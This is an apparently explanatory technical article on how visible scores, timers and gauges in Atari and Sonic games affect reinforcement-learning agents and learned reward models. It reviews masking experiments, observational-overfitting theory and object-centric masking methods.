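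In the test, both balls reached the agent's side at the same time but too far apart for it to hit both. Each agent faced the same 100 situations under every combination of an opponent's score from 0 to 20 and its own score from 0 to 40, for a total of 861 score pairs and 86,100 choices per agent. Because the situations were the same for every pair, differences between pairs suggest that the displayed numbers caused them. Each choice also involved only one pair, so sudden jumps in the digits cannot explain the differences.

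The displayed scores influenced which ball the agents hit, but the effect varied, and Beylier and colleagues sorted the agents into five groups. Agents in one group mostly chose the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, then tended to choose the second. This may be sensible, because the game ends at 41 points and hitting the second ball earns a point immediately. In another group, the preference depended on whether the opponent's score was above or below 10. This dependence has no obvious purpose.

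These agents had all trained on the same game with the same algorithm, so how one agent uses a score may not be typical even of agents trained the same way. This is a particular concern for the Amidar result, which comes from a single trained agent.

The Pong experiment doesn't show how strongly the display influenced the agents. Before comparing the agents, the researchers rescaled each one's results to a common range of variation. An agent whose preference for the first ball varied between 49% and 51% could therefore produce as vivid a pattern as one whose preference varied between 10% and 90%. The researchers also recorded which ball each agent hit but not how many points it earned, so the experiment shows that the display affected the agents' actions but not that it affected their reward.

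## Sonic: training with the scoreboard blacked out

Song and colleagues tested whether agents trained without the scoreboard would do better on new levels of Sonic the Hedgehog by covering it with a black rectangle during training. The Amidar and Pong experiments could not test this because they altered the display for agents that had already learned with it. The Sonic agents trained with the scoreboard covered earned about 10% more on unseen levels, but still far less than on their training levels.

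### The benchmark

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Sonic benchmark to measure how well agents carry what they learn from one level to another. It has 58 levels from three similar games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. In each level the player runs and jumps through a landscape that scrolls sideways.

Each zone in the games has its own scenery and objects, and most zones contain more than one level, called acts, with different layouts. Nichol and colleagues chose the test levels by picking zones at random and holding out one act from each. For example, Green Hill Zone Act 2 is a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. Test levels therefore tend to look like training levels but have their obstacles in different places.

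The agent earns reward for moving right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000 points. Finishing also earns a bonus of up to 1,000, which falls steadily to zero over 4,500 steps. An episode ends when the agent finishes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 steps, about five minutes of play.

The benchmark uses a form of sticky actions. Each action normally lasts four frames, but with probability 0.25 the game applies the previous action during the first frame. The disturbance is mild because the delay lasts a sixtieth of a second, changes nothing if the agent keeps pressing the same buttons, and doesn't postpone later actions.

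Memorised sequences can still work under these conditions. Nichol and colleagues wrote a simple program that ignores the screen, tries out runs and jumps, and increasingly replays the sequences that scored highest. With a million steps of practice on each test level, it averaged 1,904 points, compared with 1,489 for a PPO agent that learned each level from images.

Sonic's scoreboard, in the top left corner, shows the score, a timer that counts up, and the number of rings the player has collected. The rings matter because a player who is hit while carrying them usually loses them but survives, while a player who is hit without any dies. The timer is less useful, since running right quickly is usually a good idea whatever the time. Covering the whole scoreboard therefore hides some information a good player would want.

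### The blackout result

Song and colleagues trained agents on the 47 training levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then measured their reward on the 11 test levels. They made saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and the maps highlighted the timer and parts of the background. Song and colleagues did not specify whether they computed the maps for the policy or the value estimate.

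They then trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out. They used two networks: NatureCNN, a small convolutional network based on the early Atari agents, and IMPALA, a deeper network. The appendix to Song and colleagues' conference paper gives the average test rewards:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard blacked out | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8.5%) |
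| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (10.6%) |

Switching from NatureCNN to IMPALA with the scoreboard visible raised the reward by 78 points, about as much as hiding the scoreboard did.

The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains equal 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, which the paper does not report. If each average came from three runs, the standard error of the difference would be 40 × √(2/3), or about 33 points, and the gains would be 2.7 and 3.7 standard errors. With only one run per condition, the standard error would be 57 points, and the NatureCNN gain could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because both networks improved.

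The averages could also hide large differences between levels. If the 11 test levels counted equally, an improvement of 979 points on one level would produce the whole NatureCNN gain. Scores varied widely by level in Nichol and colleagues' results, where the jointly trained PPO agent averaged 9,918 on one training level and 1,088 on another.

This is the most direct evidence so far that hiding a display can improve transfer, but it doesn't show which part of the scoreboard caused the problem, because Song and colleagues did not hide the timer, score and rings separately. They also did not black out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the screen, which would have tested whether hiding any piece of scenery has a similar effect.

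It is also unclear whether the rectangle stayed in place during testing, because the paper mentions it only when describing training. If the scoreboard reappeared, the agents trained without it improved even though the test images were unfamiliar, so the benefit of that training may be larger than the table suggests.

The experiment shows little about how much the scoreboard helps on the training levels. Song and colleagues describe training to a reward of 5,000 as part of their general set-up. If they applied the same target to the masked agents, masked and unmasked agents would have had similar training rewards by design. One group could still have taken longer to reach the target, but the paper doesn't give training times.

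### How much of the gap did it close?

With the scoreboard visible, the NatureCNN agent's reward fell from about 5,000 in training to 1,052 in testing, a generalization gap of 3,948. The 89-point gain from blacking out the scoreboard closes 2.3% of that gap. For IMPALA, the gain was 120 points, which closes 3.1% of a 3,870-point gap.

These percentages assume that training and test rewards are on the same scale. The training figure is probably on the benchmark's scale, because Nichol and colleagues' joint PPO agent averaged a similar 5,084 points on the same 47 levels. It is less clear whether the test figure is too, because Song and colleagues write that the test levels were "partitioned into starting positions", which may mean some episodes began partway through a level.

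An agent that starts halfway through a level could earn at most about 4,500 points for distance if the researchers kept the original scale. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent playing as well as it did in training would earn 2,500 points from the test positions instead of 5,000. The gaps would then be 1,448 and 1,370 points, and hiding the scoreboard would close only 6% and 9% of them, respectively.

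The size of the remaining gap isn't surprising, since the agent has never seen the test levels' layouts. An agent that learned when to jump in Green Hill Zone Act 1 faces different pits and enemies in Act 2, and changing the scoreboard can't teach it where they are.

### Clouds and textures

The black rectangle also left other signs of progress visible. The saliency maps highlighted clouds and background textures, and Song and colleagues attribute this to the way the game scrolls. As Sonic runs right, the background moves left, so its position indicates how far he has come.

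The timer and the clouds both indicate progress, so an agent trained without a timer could use the clouds instead. The blackout result may therefore understate how much progress cues harm transfer.

Scenery is a particularly misleading cue in the benchmark's test levels. An agent might learn in Act 1 that a certain background hill comes just before a pit, but in Act 2 of the same zone, an identical-looking hill may be followed by solid ground. The agent would then jump needlessly, and might land on an enemy or miss a platform.

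Hiding the background is much harder than hiding the scoreboard because the background moves and surrounds the objects that the player needs to see. A mask would have to separate decorative clouds from platforms in every frame. Some scenery is also useful because it helps an agent recognise the zone. Zones differ in their hazards, so this can help the agent anticipate what kinds of object it will meet, even if it can't predict where.

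### An agent that sees only the scoreboard

Song and colleagues also trained an agent that received only the scoreboard. It reached a reward of 5,000 without seeing Sonic, the ground or any enemies. The agent had to rely on memorised actions, and the researchers attribute its success to the scoreboard's correlation with progress.

That explanation is incomplete. The timer and ring count both start at zero on every level. An agent that receives the same image at the start of 47 levels must use the same action probabilities in each, although the levels soon require different moves. The paper does not explain how the agent tells the levels apart.

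The changing numbers could help an agent identify the level. If it always begins by running right, it might have ten rings after four seconds on one level and none on another. It would have to play the opening seconds without knowing which level it was on, but could switch to a memorised route once it could tell from the combination of time, rings and score.

The score might even identify a level from the start. Each level begins from a save state, a snapshot of the console's memory. The score carries over between levels in these games, so a snapshot made by playing through the game could include points from earlier levels. Nichol and colleagues don't describe how they made the snapshots.

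The scenery behind the digits is another possible clue. The Sonic games draw the scoreboard directly over the landscape, so if the researchers simply cropped the top left corner, the agent would also have received a patch of sky, rock or wall. The patch's colours could identify the zone, and its movement could show how fast Sonic was running.

All these explanations depend on the agent seeing more than the time. The preprint refers to an agent that saw only the scoreboard, but the conference version refers to one that saw only the timer. *Generalization Mysteries in Reinforcement Learning*, a later set of slides by Song, Jiang and colleagues, also mentions only the timer.

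The result would be much harder to explain if the agent could use only the timer. The timer shows the same numbers on every level and changes only once a second, while the agent acts about 15 times a second. At best, the agent could follow one rough schedule for all 47 levels, such as running for three seconds and then jumping more often. Such a schedule seems unlikely to earn 5,000 points on average, about as much as Nichol and colleagues' agent earned with the whole screen.

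Another possibility is that the agent trained on fewer levels. The paper describes a 47-level set-up but doesn't restate the number of levels when it reports the scoreboard-only result. With a single level, the agent could use the clock to time a memorised sequence of actions without having to identify the level.

A separate experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that memorising dozens of levels is difficult even when the input does identify them. They built artificial control tasks in which every level had the same underlying problem but converted its state into an image differently, and they gave the networks only this level-specific image. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5. A still larger version of IMPALA failed with 2. These limits may not apply to Sonic, which is very different from the artificial tasks, but they make the 47-level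 result more surprising.

The scoreboard-only agent had to use the scoreboard, but an agent that sees the whole screen might not, even if the scoreboard contains enough information to reach 5,000 points. The evidence that ordinary agents used the scoreboard comes from the saliency maps and, indirectly, from the improvement when it was hidden.

### A model of observational overfitting

Song and colleagues use the term *observational overfitting* for cases where an agent learns from features of the image that have no bearing on how the game works. Their formal model describes an observation as

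φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of its objects, and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same thing on every level, such as the player and the monsters. The function g_θ produces features that depend on the level, such as background textures. The function h combines the two into an image.

In this model, levels differ only in appearance. The same action in the same state has the same effect on every level, so one policy can be optimal for all of them. A policy that uses only f earns the same reward on each level, so any generalization gap must come from using g_θ.

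Sonic is more complicated because the layouts change too, so an agent can read the shared features perfectly and still fail at an obstacle it has never seen. The model therefore describes only part of the Sonic gap, which is consistent with the modest gain from hiding the scoreboard.

The timer also fits the model less neatly than a background does, because a reading of 0:20 looks the same on every level. But if s is Sonic's position, the time at which he gets there depends on the obstacles along the way, so at 0:20 he might be approaching a pit on one level and a wall on another. The link between the clock and the correct action is therefore specific to the level, and Song and colleagues say the scoreboard can be interpreted as part of g_θ.

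### Why training doesn't remove the level-specific features

Song and colleagues analysed a linear control problem to show how this kind of overfitting arises. A simplified version, with single numbers in place of their vectors, illustrates the mechanism.

Suppose an agent is at distance s from a target and chooses a movement a. Its cost is ½(s + a)², so the ideal movement is a = −s. The agent doesn't receive s directly. It receives a shared feature, f = s, and a level-specific feature, g = θs, where θ is 1 on the training level and −1 on a new level. Its policy is

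a = k₁f + k₂g

On the training level, f and g are equal, so the distance left after the move is (1 + k₁ + k₂)s. Any pair of weights that adds up to −1 gives a perfect result. On the new level, the distance left is (1 + k₁ − k₂)s, and the same policies give very different results:

| k₁ (shared) | k₂ (level-specific) | Distance left, training level | Distance left, new level |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
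| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | s |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2s |

The training reward can't distinguish between these policies. Which one the agent learns depends on the training method. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the cost, and on the training level both derivatives are

(1 + k₁ + k₂)s²

The two weights therefore always change by the same amount. If both start at zero, they end at −0.5, and the agent makes no progress on the new level. Song and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their full problem with one training level, where the learned part of the policy splits equally between shared and level-specific features.

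The starting weights matter too. Training changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays the same. If k₁ starts at 0.3 and k₂ at −0.1, they end at −0.3 and −0.7. The agent still solves the training level perfectly, but on the new level it ends up 1.4 times as far from the target as it began. Neural networks start from random weights, so some of their initial dependence on irrelevant features can survive training.

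More training levels help. If each level's specific features are unrelated to the other levels', the analysis by Song and colleagues implies that gradient descent from zero gives the shared features a weight of m/(m + 1) after training on m levels, and each level's specific features the remaining 1/(m + 1). The shared features therefore get half the weight with one level and about 98% with 47.

The example explains why an agent that plays the training levels perfectly can still depend partly on level-specific features. We can't use it to predict how large that dependence will be in a game, or to conclude that 47 Sonic levels are enough to remove the problem, because Sonic agents use non-linear networks, start from random weights and face new layouts. Sonic levels also share scenery within zones, so their level-specific features are related.

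In a harder version with many steps, Song and colleagues found that the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new.

They also note that explicitly penalizing the weights on the g_θ inputs would easily solve the artificial problem, because those inputs are always in the same place. Blacking out the scoreboard is an extreme version of that penalty, since the network can't use those pixels at all. Blacking out a fixed area works for a scoreboard that stays in one corner, but not for clouds that move across the screen.

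### Separating the policy from the value function

A policy can pick up level-specific features directly, as in the linear example, which has no value function. Raileanu and Fergus describe an indirect route, through the layers that a policy shares with a value function.

A clock may matter less for predicting value in Sonic, which gives reward throughout the level, than in the Ninja example, where the only reward comes at the goal. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Nichol and colleagues used, a reward 300 steps (20 seconds) away is worth about 5% of an immediate one, so the value estimate depends mainly on how far Sonic will run in the next several seconds.

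A timer can help to predict this if the network can also identify the level. It might learn that at 0:20 Sonic reaches a wall and stops making progress on one level, but runs down a long slope on another. Neither prediction helps on a new layout. Song and colleagues' results don't show whether the scoreboard affected their agents through the value function in this way or through the policy itself.

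Raileanu and Fergus argue that simply giving the policy and value function separate networks isn't enough to fix the problem. They cite earlier work by Karl Cobbe and colleagues, in which agents with fully separate networks learned much more slowly and made no visible progress on many Procgen games. Predicting value gives a network something to learn from at every step. A separate policy network loses that help and has to learn from the policy signal alone, which is noisy and often sparse.

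In Raileanu and Fergus's method, the policy network gets a similarly frequent learning signal from predicting the advantage. A separate value network still learns to predict the return, because the algorithm needs that prediction to calculate the advantage.

They also add a second network, called a discriminator, to discourage the policy from representing time. The discriminator receives the policy network's features for two moments from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first moment came earlier. It learns to get the order right, while the policy network learns to make the order impossible to tell. For each pair, the policy network tries to minimise

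−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

This is smallest when D is 0.5, meaning that the discriminator can only guess.

A visible timer would make it easy for the discriminator to identify which observation came later, because the later one always has the larger reading. To fool the discriminator, the policy network would have to discard the timer from its features. The same would apply to scrolling scenery that reveals the order. Unlike covering the display with a black rectangle, this method doesn't require anyone to know in advance where the progress cues are.

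It could also remove information that the policy needs, such as the changing light in Enduro, which shows the order of events as clearly as a clock would. Masking by hand at least lets an experimenter choose which displays to keep.

With separate policy and value networks, the Sonic experiment could hide the scoreboard from only one of them. In one agent, the policy network would receive the masked screen and the value network would receive the full one. Comparing this agent with one whose networks both receive the masked screen would show whether hiding the scoreboard from the policy is enough to cause the harm. A third agent, with the scoreboard hidden only from the value network, would test whether most of the harm instead comes through the value estimates used in training.

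## Seaquest and Breakout: reward models with the score removed

A reward model is a network that learns to predict reward, so that its predictions can train an agent in place of the game's own reward. Masking matters most for these models because the score display nearly shows the reward they have to predict. The Sonic and Amidar agents received their reward separately, so the digits were at most an extra clue. A reward model can predict reward accurately from changes in the digits alone, but it would then have learned nothing that applies to tasks without a scoreboard, which are the tasks researchers develop reward models for.

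### Learning reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games without giving them the game's reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's play, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and chose the better one. The reward model r̂ assigns a number to each step, and the sums over the two clips determine how likely the person is to prefer clip 1:

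P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂))

If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in clip 1 and 1 in clip 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 88%. Training fits r̂ to the recorded choices, while the agent learns to maximise r̂ and its play supplies new clips.

In many runs, a program replaced the person and always chose the clip with more true reward. In a game where the score only rises, a network could predict most of these choices by counting changes in the digits. Human choices follow the score less closely. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that people judging Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the digits would be less useful for predicting their judgements.

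### What three studies hid

Both studies blacked out the score so that the network could not infer the reward from it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) hid more of the display in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, learns a reward model from recordings of play ranked from worst to best, then trains an agent on the model's predictions.

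| Study | Hidden in every game | Also hidden in some games |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Score | Beam Rider: enemy ship count. Enduro: speedometer |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Score | None listed |
| Brown and colleagues | Score and lives | Beam Rider: sector number and enemy ship count. Enduro: bottom half of the dashboard. Seaquest: oxygen meter and diver count. Hero: power level and inventory |

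Only Brown and colleagues report masking the number of lives. The other two papers don't mention covering life icons, but describe withholding the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. (Christiano and colleagues' appendix also lists life loss as ending an episode, which seems to conflict with withholding those signals.) When a program supplied the preferences, it penalised the game ending in all games except Pong, and the agent had to learn this penalty through the reward model.

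Withholding these signals may have hurt the agents' play. The Seaquest agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained never learned to surface for oxygen. The researchers explain that an agent could gain more reward by staying underwater and shooting enemies than it lost from the small penalty when the game ended.

The studies also differ in which networks received the masked images. In the two preference studies, the policy and the reward model had the same input. Brown and colleagues describe masking only "when learning and predicting rewards", so their agents may have seen the whole screen. If so, an agent could use a gauge to play well even though the reward model could not use it as a shortcut.

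The three papers give a good reason for masking the score, but none measures the effect by comparing a masked reward model with an unmasked one. Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, such as training one reward model instead of several, but kept the score hidden throughout.

### Signs of progress that remained

Masking was especially important for T-REX because of how Brown and colleagues chose its training examples. For every game except Enduro, they took an excerpt from each of two recordings and made sure that the excerpt from the better recording started no earlier in the game than the other. A score usually rises during a game, and rises faster in a better one, so the better excerpt would tend to show a higher number. The researchers masked the score partly so that the network could not simply recognise how many digits the score had. This shortcut depends on the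 size of the score, whereas a network predicting reward at each step only needs to detect when the score changes.

Objects in the playing area still showed progress. In Breakout, the reward model predicted the highest reward for an image with many bricks missing and the lowest for one with none missing. In Space Invaders, the model predicted the highest reward for a screen with no aliens left and the lowest for the start of the game. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognise late stages of a game from the objects instead of the score digits. This can still be useful, since the aim of Breakout is to clear bricks. The Breakout agent averaged 221 points, while the best recording in its training data reached 32.

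The Enduro mask also left part of the display visible. It covered the bottom half of the dashboard to hide the car's position in the race, but part of the highlighted area in the reward model's heat maps was still over the odometer. For Enduro, the researchers trained on almost complete recordings, with frames removed at regular intervals. A better drive would usually cover more distance, so the odometer could have helped the network rank the recordings.

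The researchers made the maps by covering patches of 3 by 3 pixels with the game's background colour and recording the change in predicted reward. The maps are only suggestive, because the researchers printed them for only the highest and lowest predictions in each game and did not retrain the model with the odometer hidden. In Seaquest, where the mask covered the score, lives, oxygen and diver count, the maps highlighted nearby enemies and the submarine.

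### A mask in slightly the wrong place

Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that masking the score inconsistently can ruin an agent's performance. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then improved using a reward model. When the black area over the score was slightly misaligned between the recordings and the agents' own games, scores fell to zero in the games that relied heavily on demonstrations. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers identify Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert as the games that benefited most from demonstrations.

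The paper calls the misalignment small but doesn't give its size. If the score was hidden in both sets of images, missing information can't explain the collapse. The position of the black area may instead have let the network distinguish the expert's games from its own, so what it learned from the expert did not carry over. The researchers tried to make the agent less sensitive by adding noise and more regularisation (constraints that discourage overfitting), but this hurt performance considerably.

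The finding concerns the agent, and the paper doesn't report how the misalignment affected the reward model.

### Why the timing of the score matters

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, by Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell, examined reward models trained with the score visible. The researchers recorded games played by an expert agent and trained a network to predict the true reward at each step, which was 1 when the agent scored and 0 otherwise. This is easier than learning from human comparisons because every training example is labelled with the correct reward. The network received the last four frames uncropped, including the score.

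The researchers made heat maps by blurring parts of the image, as Greydanus and colleagues had done for policies. In Breakout, the ball was usually the area that mattered most. In Seaquest, it was the score. Michaud and colleagues trace the difference to when each game updates its display:

| Moment | Reward | Latest digits in Seaquest | Latest digits in Breakout |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Before a hit | 0 | Old score | Old score |
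| Hit | 1 | New score | Old score |
| Next step | 0 | New score | New score |

In Seaquest, the newest frame already shows the higher score when the reward arrives, while the older frames in the input show the previous score. The network can predict the reward by comparing the frames, without being able to read the numbers. In Breakout, the digits change one step too late for this, so the network has to use other evidence, such as whether the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them.

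The explanation is convincing, but the researchers did not test it by changing the timing. The games also differ in other ways, and Breakout's ball may be an easier cue than Seaquest's many moving objects. Delaying Seaquest's score by one step and retraining the network would show whether its attention moved to the submarine and enemies.

A one-step delay would offer much less protection in preference learning, where training depends on the total predicted reward over a clip. A network that detected each point one step late would usually still assign it to the correct clip. In a clip of 25 steps, it would miss only a point scored on the last step, and it could mistakenly count one scored just before the clip began. Breakout's score could therefore still be a shortcut for Christiano and colleagues' reward models, even though it was of little use to Michaud and colleagues' network.

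### Removing the score from a trained reward model

Michaud and colleagues then removed the score and ran the reward models without retraining them. The Breakout model still predicted 0 or 1 at the right moments. The Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier, which supports the heat-map evidence that it had been using the score.

The Breakout result makes it less likely that a missing score display would disrupt a network of this kind whatever the game. It isn't a complete control, because a network that has learned to use part of the screen may also be more sensitive to an unfamiliar image there. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers removed the digits.

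If the Seaquest model had only detected changes in the score, it should have predicted zero throughout when a constant patch replaced the score. Its noisy output suggests that other parts of the image also affected its predictions, or that the altered display disrupted them.

The researchers did not train a second reward model on masked recordings. Such a model might have learned to recognise a torpedo hitting an enemy, or it might have predicted reward less accurately.

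### What happened to the agents

The researchers also trained agents with PPO for 10 million steps, with and without the score in the image. Some agents learned from the game's true reward and others from a reward model's predictions. Every reward model had learned with the score visible. The table gives all the agents' returns, measured with the true reward.

| Game and display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
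|---|---:|---:|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Change | −28% | −37% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |
| Change | −47% | −24% |

The agents trained on the true reward did not use a reward model. Those that had the score hidden throughout training did 28% and 47% worse than ordinary agents, which suggests that the display may have helped the agents learn. These agents played the same game in training and testing, so the result doesn't conflict with the gain on unseen Sonic levels.

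But *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* doesn't report the number of training runs or how much their results varied. If each figure came from one run, and repeated runs had a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 28%, as large as the fall in Breakout. The fall in Seaquest would be about 1.6 standard deviations, which is suggestive but could be chance.

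The reward model probably didn't cause the loss in Breakout either. Its predictions hardly changed when the score disappeared, yet the agent trained on them earned 37% less. The agent trained on the true reward also did worse. Hiding the score may have made it harder for both agents to learn, or the differences may be random variation between runs.

In Seaquest, where the reward model did become noisier, the agent trained on its predictions lost a smaller share of its return when the score was hidden than the agent trained on the true reward did. It earned 41% as much as the true-reward agent with the score visible and 58% as much without it. If noise had been the main cause of the loss, the percentage should have fallen. Without any measure of spread, the increase isn't evidence that the noise helped, but nothing in the table suggests that it did much harm.

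Michaud and colleagues call the performance of the Seaquest agents trained on the learned reward "somewhat comparable", referring to the fall from 712 to 540 rather than the larger fall from 1,746 to 934. That is a fair description of a 24% difference when the normal variation between runs is unknown, but it doesn't show that the two agents were equally good.

### How a poor reward model can train a good agent

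A noisy reward can still train an agent because learning combines many predictions. If the errors are random and scoring still receives a higher predicted reward on average, the agent can learn to score. Some changes to a reward model, such as multiplying every prediction by 10, don't change the best policy.

Michaud and colleagues found a clearer example in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. When the researchers erased the goal from the image, the reward model predicted a reward close to 1. It had apparently learned to give a reward when no goal was visible, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives.

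The researchers then placed goals in both corners. When the agent reached one goal, the other stayed visible, and the model predicted a reward of about 0 instead of 1. When the agent was elsewhere, it predicted a slightly negative reward. So reaching a goal still earned the agent more than staying away, and agents trained on this model performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that the model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would learn to go to that object instead.

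A reward model that relies on the displayed score could train a good Seaquest player as long as the score stayed on the screen, because the digits normally change only when the agent earns points. Good play would therefore not show that the model had learned which events in the game earn reward.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can often read a displayed number without any training on the game. *VideoGameBench* (2025) has them play from raw game frames and doesn't allow added overlays or extra information, so any score the game shows remains visible. *AtariBench* (2026) adds a line of text whenever the model receives a positive or negative reward or loses a life, so masking the score in the images would still leave a written signal for each reward.

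Both benchmarks test players, so they don't show how a vision-language model would use the score when judging play to supply the reward. An experimenter could test this by showing the model two copies of the same clip with different scores edited into the display. If the model gave the copy with the higher score a higher rating, the displayed score would be influencing the reward.

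## Object masks and the gauges an agent needs

Unlike a score, which records what has already happened, some gauges show what a player has to do next, so an agent that can't see them lacks information it needs to play. This matters most for methods that hide everything except a list of chosen objects, because they can hide a gauge by accident if it is left off the list.

### Seaquest's oxygen bar

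Seaquest's submarine uses up oxygen underwater, and the player loses a life when it runs out. The bar at the bottom of the screen is the only direct sign of how much is left. The game also penalizes surfacing too early. According to the Farama Foundation's description of the game, a player who has to surface with fewer than six rescued divers loses one of them. The game also gets harder each time the player surfaces.

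An agent that receives four frames at a time sees about a quarter of a second of play, so without the bar it can't tell how long it has been under water. The best it can do is surface at random moments. Suppose a full tank lasts 60 seconds and the agent starts its ascent with probability 1/30 in each second. The chance that it is still under water when the tank runs out is (29/30)⁶⁰, or about 13%, and half of its dives end within 21 seconds. Doubling the probability cuts the chance of drowning to under 2%, but half of the dives then end within about 10 seconds. An agent that can see the bar avoids this trade-off, and so could an agent with enough memory to count the seconds.

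Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, found signs that an agent was using the bar. They added an attention module to a PPO agent, between the layers that detect visual features and the layers that use them. The module gives each location a positive number and multiplies the features there by that number.

The researchers built a coarse version and a fine one, in which each unit covers a smaller part of the screen. In Seaquest, the fine version's attention fell on objects in the game and on the oxygen bar. As the bar neared empty, attention concentrated around it and the submarine rose to refill its oxygen.

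No masking test supports this reading. Nikulin and colleagues did not cover the bar or change its length, and their evidence is two printed frames and a gameplay video. If the policy and the value estimate shared the attention module, as they do in many PPO agents, the bar could have mattered mainly to the value estimate, which should fall as a death approaches. The agent with the clearest maps averaged 1,368 points in Seaquest, compared with 1,920 for the same algorithm without attention and 2,440 for the coarse version.

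An experimenter could find out whether an agent relies on the oxygen bar by painting a full bar over an emptying one. An agent that relies on it would stay underwater until the oxygen ran out. Painting a nearly empty bar just after a refill should make the same agent surface again at once. The change has to be made in the image, because changing the oxygen level in the game's memory would also change how long the submarine can stay down.

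The test needs an agent that has learned to surface, and many have not. In their study of simplified Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues report a Seaquest score of 1,836 (95% confidence interval 1,826 to 1,840) for a PPO agent trained on ordinary images for 200 million frames. The narrow interval suggests that most games ended at about the same point, as they would if the agent never surfaced for oxygen, although the paper doesn't give causes of death. Covering the oxygen bar would probably make little difference to such an agent. Their C51 agent, a variant of the deep Q-network that predicts a range of possible returns, would be a better subject. It scored 123,623, which it could hardly have done without surfacing many times.

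### Keeping objects instead of hiding regions

Earlier experiments masked a chosen rectangle and left the rest of the frame visible. OCCAM, the method introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), instead finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else. It aims to stop agents from relying on irrelevant background details.

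OCCAM needs only a box around each object, which many kinds of detector could supply. The experiments used boxes from OCAtari, an object-tracking package. *OCAtari* (2023) describes two ways to find objects. One searches the picture for the colours of each type of object, draws boxes around the matching pixels and uses position to tell similar objects apart. The other reads the objects' positions from the console's memory, which is up to 50 times faster. Both depend on game-specific knowledge, so the experiments don't show how well OCCAM would work with a general-purpose detector.

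Blüml and colleagues compared four kinds of mask:

- **Object masks** keep the original picture inside each box and blank the background.
- **Binary masks** fill every box with white, which removes the objects' colours and shapes.
- **Class masks** fill each box with a shade that depends on the type of object.
- **Planes** put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

They trained PPO agents on 12 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with three random seeds. Each agent played ten games per seed on the original game and on altered versions, with no further training. They used sticky actions during training but not in the main tests. The table gives selected scores as interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

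| Game | Ordinary image | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 |
| Bank Heist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Boxing, fighters recoloured | −2 | 77 | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 |
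| River Raid, new colours | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 | 8,164 | 7,995 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,833 | 2,932 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 |

On the original games, the masked agents mostly matched or beat the agent that saw the ordinary image. They also coped much better with new colours, as expected for the three masks that discard colour. Changes to the rules or layout were harder. When the cars in Freeway stopped moving, which makes the road trivial to cross, agents with object or binary masks scored 0, and no agent in the comparison scored more than 8.

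### Whether a gauge counts as an object

An OCCAM mask removes the score, lives and gauges unless OCAtari lists them as objects, which depends on its `hud` option. The usage example on Ecosyste.ms' *ocatariwrappers* page, which reproduces the instructions for OCCAM's code, creates a game without setting that option. The option is off by default, so a mask made this way should remove whatever OCAtari classes as part of the HUD. Blüml and colleagues don't state which of these displays their masks kept, and the training runs may have used a different setting.

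*OCAtari* separates objects that are "decisive to play the game" from HUD elements, which usually give extra information about the player's performance. But its code for the shooting game Assault lists a health gauge as a HUD element, along with the score and lives. Health affects what happens next, so a filter meant to hide the player's performance would also hide part of the game's state. The paper also suggests that a policy should have no difficulty ignoring HUD elements, but the early deaths of the Amidar agent with a false score make this doubtful.

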